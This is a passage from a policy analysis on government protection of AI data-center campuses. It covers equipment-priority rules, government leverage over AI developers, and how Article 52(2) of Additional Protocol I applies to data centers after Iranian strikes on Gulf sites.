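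Giving designated campuses priority for scarce equipment could distort competition more than the security rules would. CRE Daily reports that the price of switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates electrical circuits, has risen 60 percent and that some electrical equipment now takes more than two years to arrive. H.R. 5927, the bill on power for AI projects, would extend the government's power to put designated orders first. A large developer with a designated campus could then get equipment that a smaller competitor or a hospital had ordered earlier. The government could reduce this unfairness by giving priority only to repairs after an attack or a disaster.

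### Government leverage over the companies

A company that depends on the government for guards, clearances or warnings may find it harder to refuse the government's other requests. An official might ask the company for early access to a model, or ask it to change which uses it forbids, and hint that continued protection depends on the answer.

After a falling-out with the AI developer Anthropic in early 2026, the government classified the company as a "supply chain risk", according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The Secretary of Defense still intended to keep Anthropic's Claude models in military systems for up to six months.

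In this dispute, the government had considerable leverage without protecting any campus, so refusing protection would not make a developer independent. But the dispute also shows why a company might hesitate to give the government another way to apply pressure, especially if replacing the government's guards or vetting service would take years.

Congress could limit the danger by writing the conditions for protection into law and letting companies appeal if an agency withdraws it. It could also bar officials who buy AI for the armed forces from making decisions about protection. These safeguards would work better for a permanent service than for classified warnings, because a company can't appeal when an agency withholds a warning the company doesn't know about.

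Protection can also give the owner leverage over the government. Once the government has declared a campus vital and spent years protecting it, the owner can more easily ask for a rescue when it runs short of money.

### Whether official status makes a campus a target

Some critics worry that official protection would make AI campuses more likely targets. A Leeds Beckett University article (2026) calls it unsurprising that data centers have become wartime targets, since countries such as Britain and the United States formally designate them as critical infrastructure.

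Iran's strikes on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are poor evidence that critical infrastructure status attracts attacks, because British and American designations do not cover those sites. The United States has also not given data centers a sector of their own. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that calls to treat data centers as critical infrastructure grew louder after the strikes, so some of the influence ran from the attacks to the push for designation.

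In the law of war, being critical infrastructure does not make something a lawful target. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a test with two parts. An object is a military objective only if:

- its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action
- destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time

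Anything that fails either part of the definition is a civilian object, and an enemy may not attack it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but Just Security explains that countries universally accept this definition and that it binds all three as customary law.

Whether a data center is a lawful target depends mainly on how the armed forces use it now and how they will use it in the future. A military contract with the owner is not enough to make it one. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have contracts to supply the US military with cloud services, but this does not make every building they own a target. If an attacker is in doubt about a site, it must treat the site as civilian.

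### Three campuses under Article 52(2)

A commercial campus that serves only businesses and the public is a civilian object, regardless of its cost or how many banks depend on it. Belonging to one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors doesn't change this, since those sectors also include hospitals, farms and waterworks. A campus also doesn't become a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that the armed forces now use elsewhere, since destroying the campus would not take the finished model away from them.

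A campus with military customers may be a lawful target if its computers analyze intelligence, support operational planning or run military AI systems. It probably would not be one if the military used it only for the personnel files of staff with no part in operations. Backup copies at other sites reduce the advantage of an attack, but Just Security concludes that they usually do not eliminate it.

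If a building serves both military and civilian customers, the whole building can become a military objective. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it separately, while the International Committee of the Red Cross says that an attacker must.

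A company could therefore reduce the danger by putting all its military work in one separate building. At an eight-building campus like Abilene, the other seven would have a stronger claim to civilian protection. This would help only if an attacker respected that claim and could hit one building without damaging its neighbors.

A campus on a military base is at greater risk even if all its customers are civilians. The base is usually a lawful target, and experts disagree on how to treat civilian buildings inside it. A missile aimed at a runway or command post could also miss and hit the data center.

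American campuses are in one respect more likely than the Gulf sites to do work that makes them lawful targets, because the government generally requires cloud companies to keep its data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises. Critical defense facility status would be a further sign of military use, since the Secretary of Energy can grant it only to a site that is critical to the country's defense. But a campus would become a lawful target because of its military work, not its status.

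### Attackers choose by value

An enemy chooses targets mainly for the damage their loss would cause, and can usually identify a gigawatt campus without an official list, because satellite images show the buildings and companies announce their biggest projects. On March 11, 2026, an Iranian news agency listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google, according to The Intercept (2026). The agency appears to have chosen the sites for their owners and possible uses.

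Iran also struck the Amazon sites without first establishing that they had a military use, which the law requires of an attacker. It said it had struck them to find out what part they played in enemy operations. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds no public information that settles whether the sites were contributing to military operations. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that such strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. Civilian status did not prevent the drone strikes, though it can support a later prosecution.

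The law of war matters even less for attacks by a lone saboteur or an anarchist cell. These are ordinary crimes whatever the site's status, and the substation in Mesa became a bomb target without any special designation.

Two forms of state protection could increase the danger to campuses. A public ranking of the most important campuses would show attackers which sites have no substitute, so the government should keep such a list confidential. Placing an air-defense battery beside a civilian campus in wartime would protect it from some missiles, but the battery is a military objective, so the enemy would have a lawful reason to fire at a target next to the campus.
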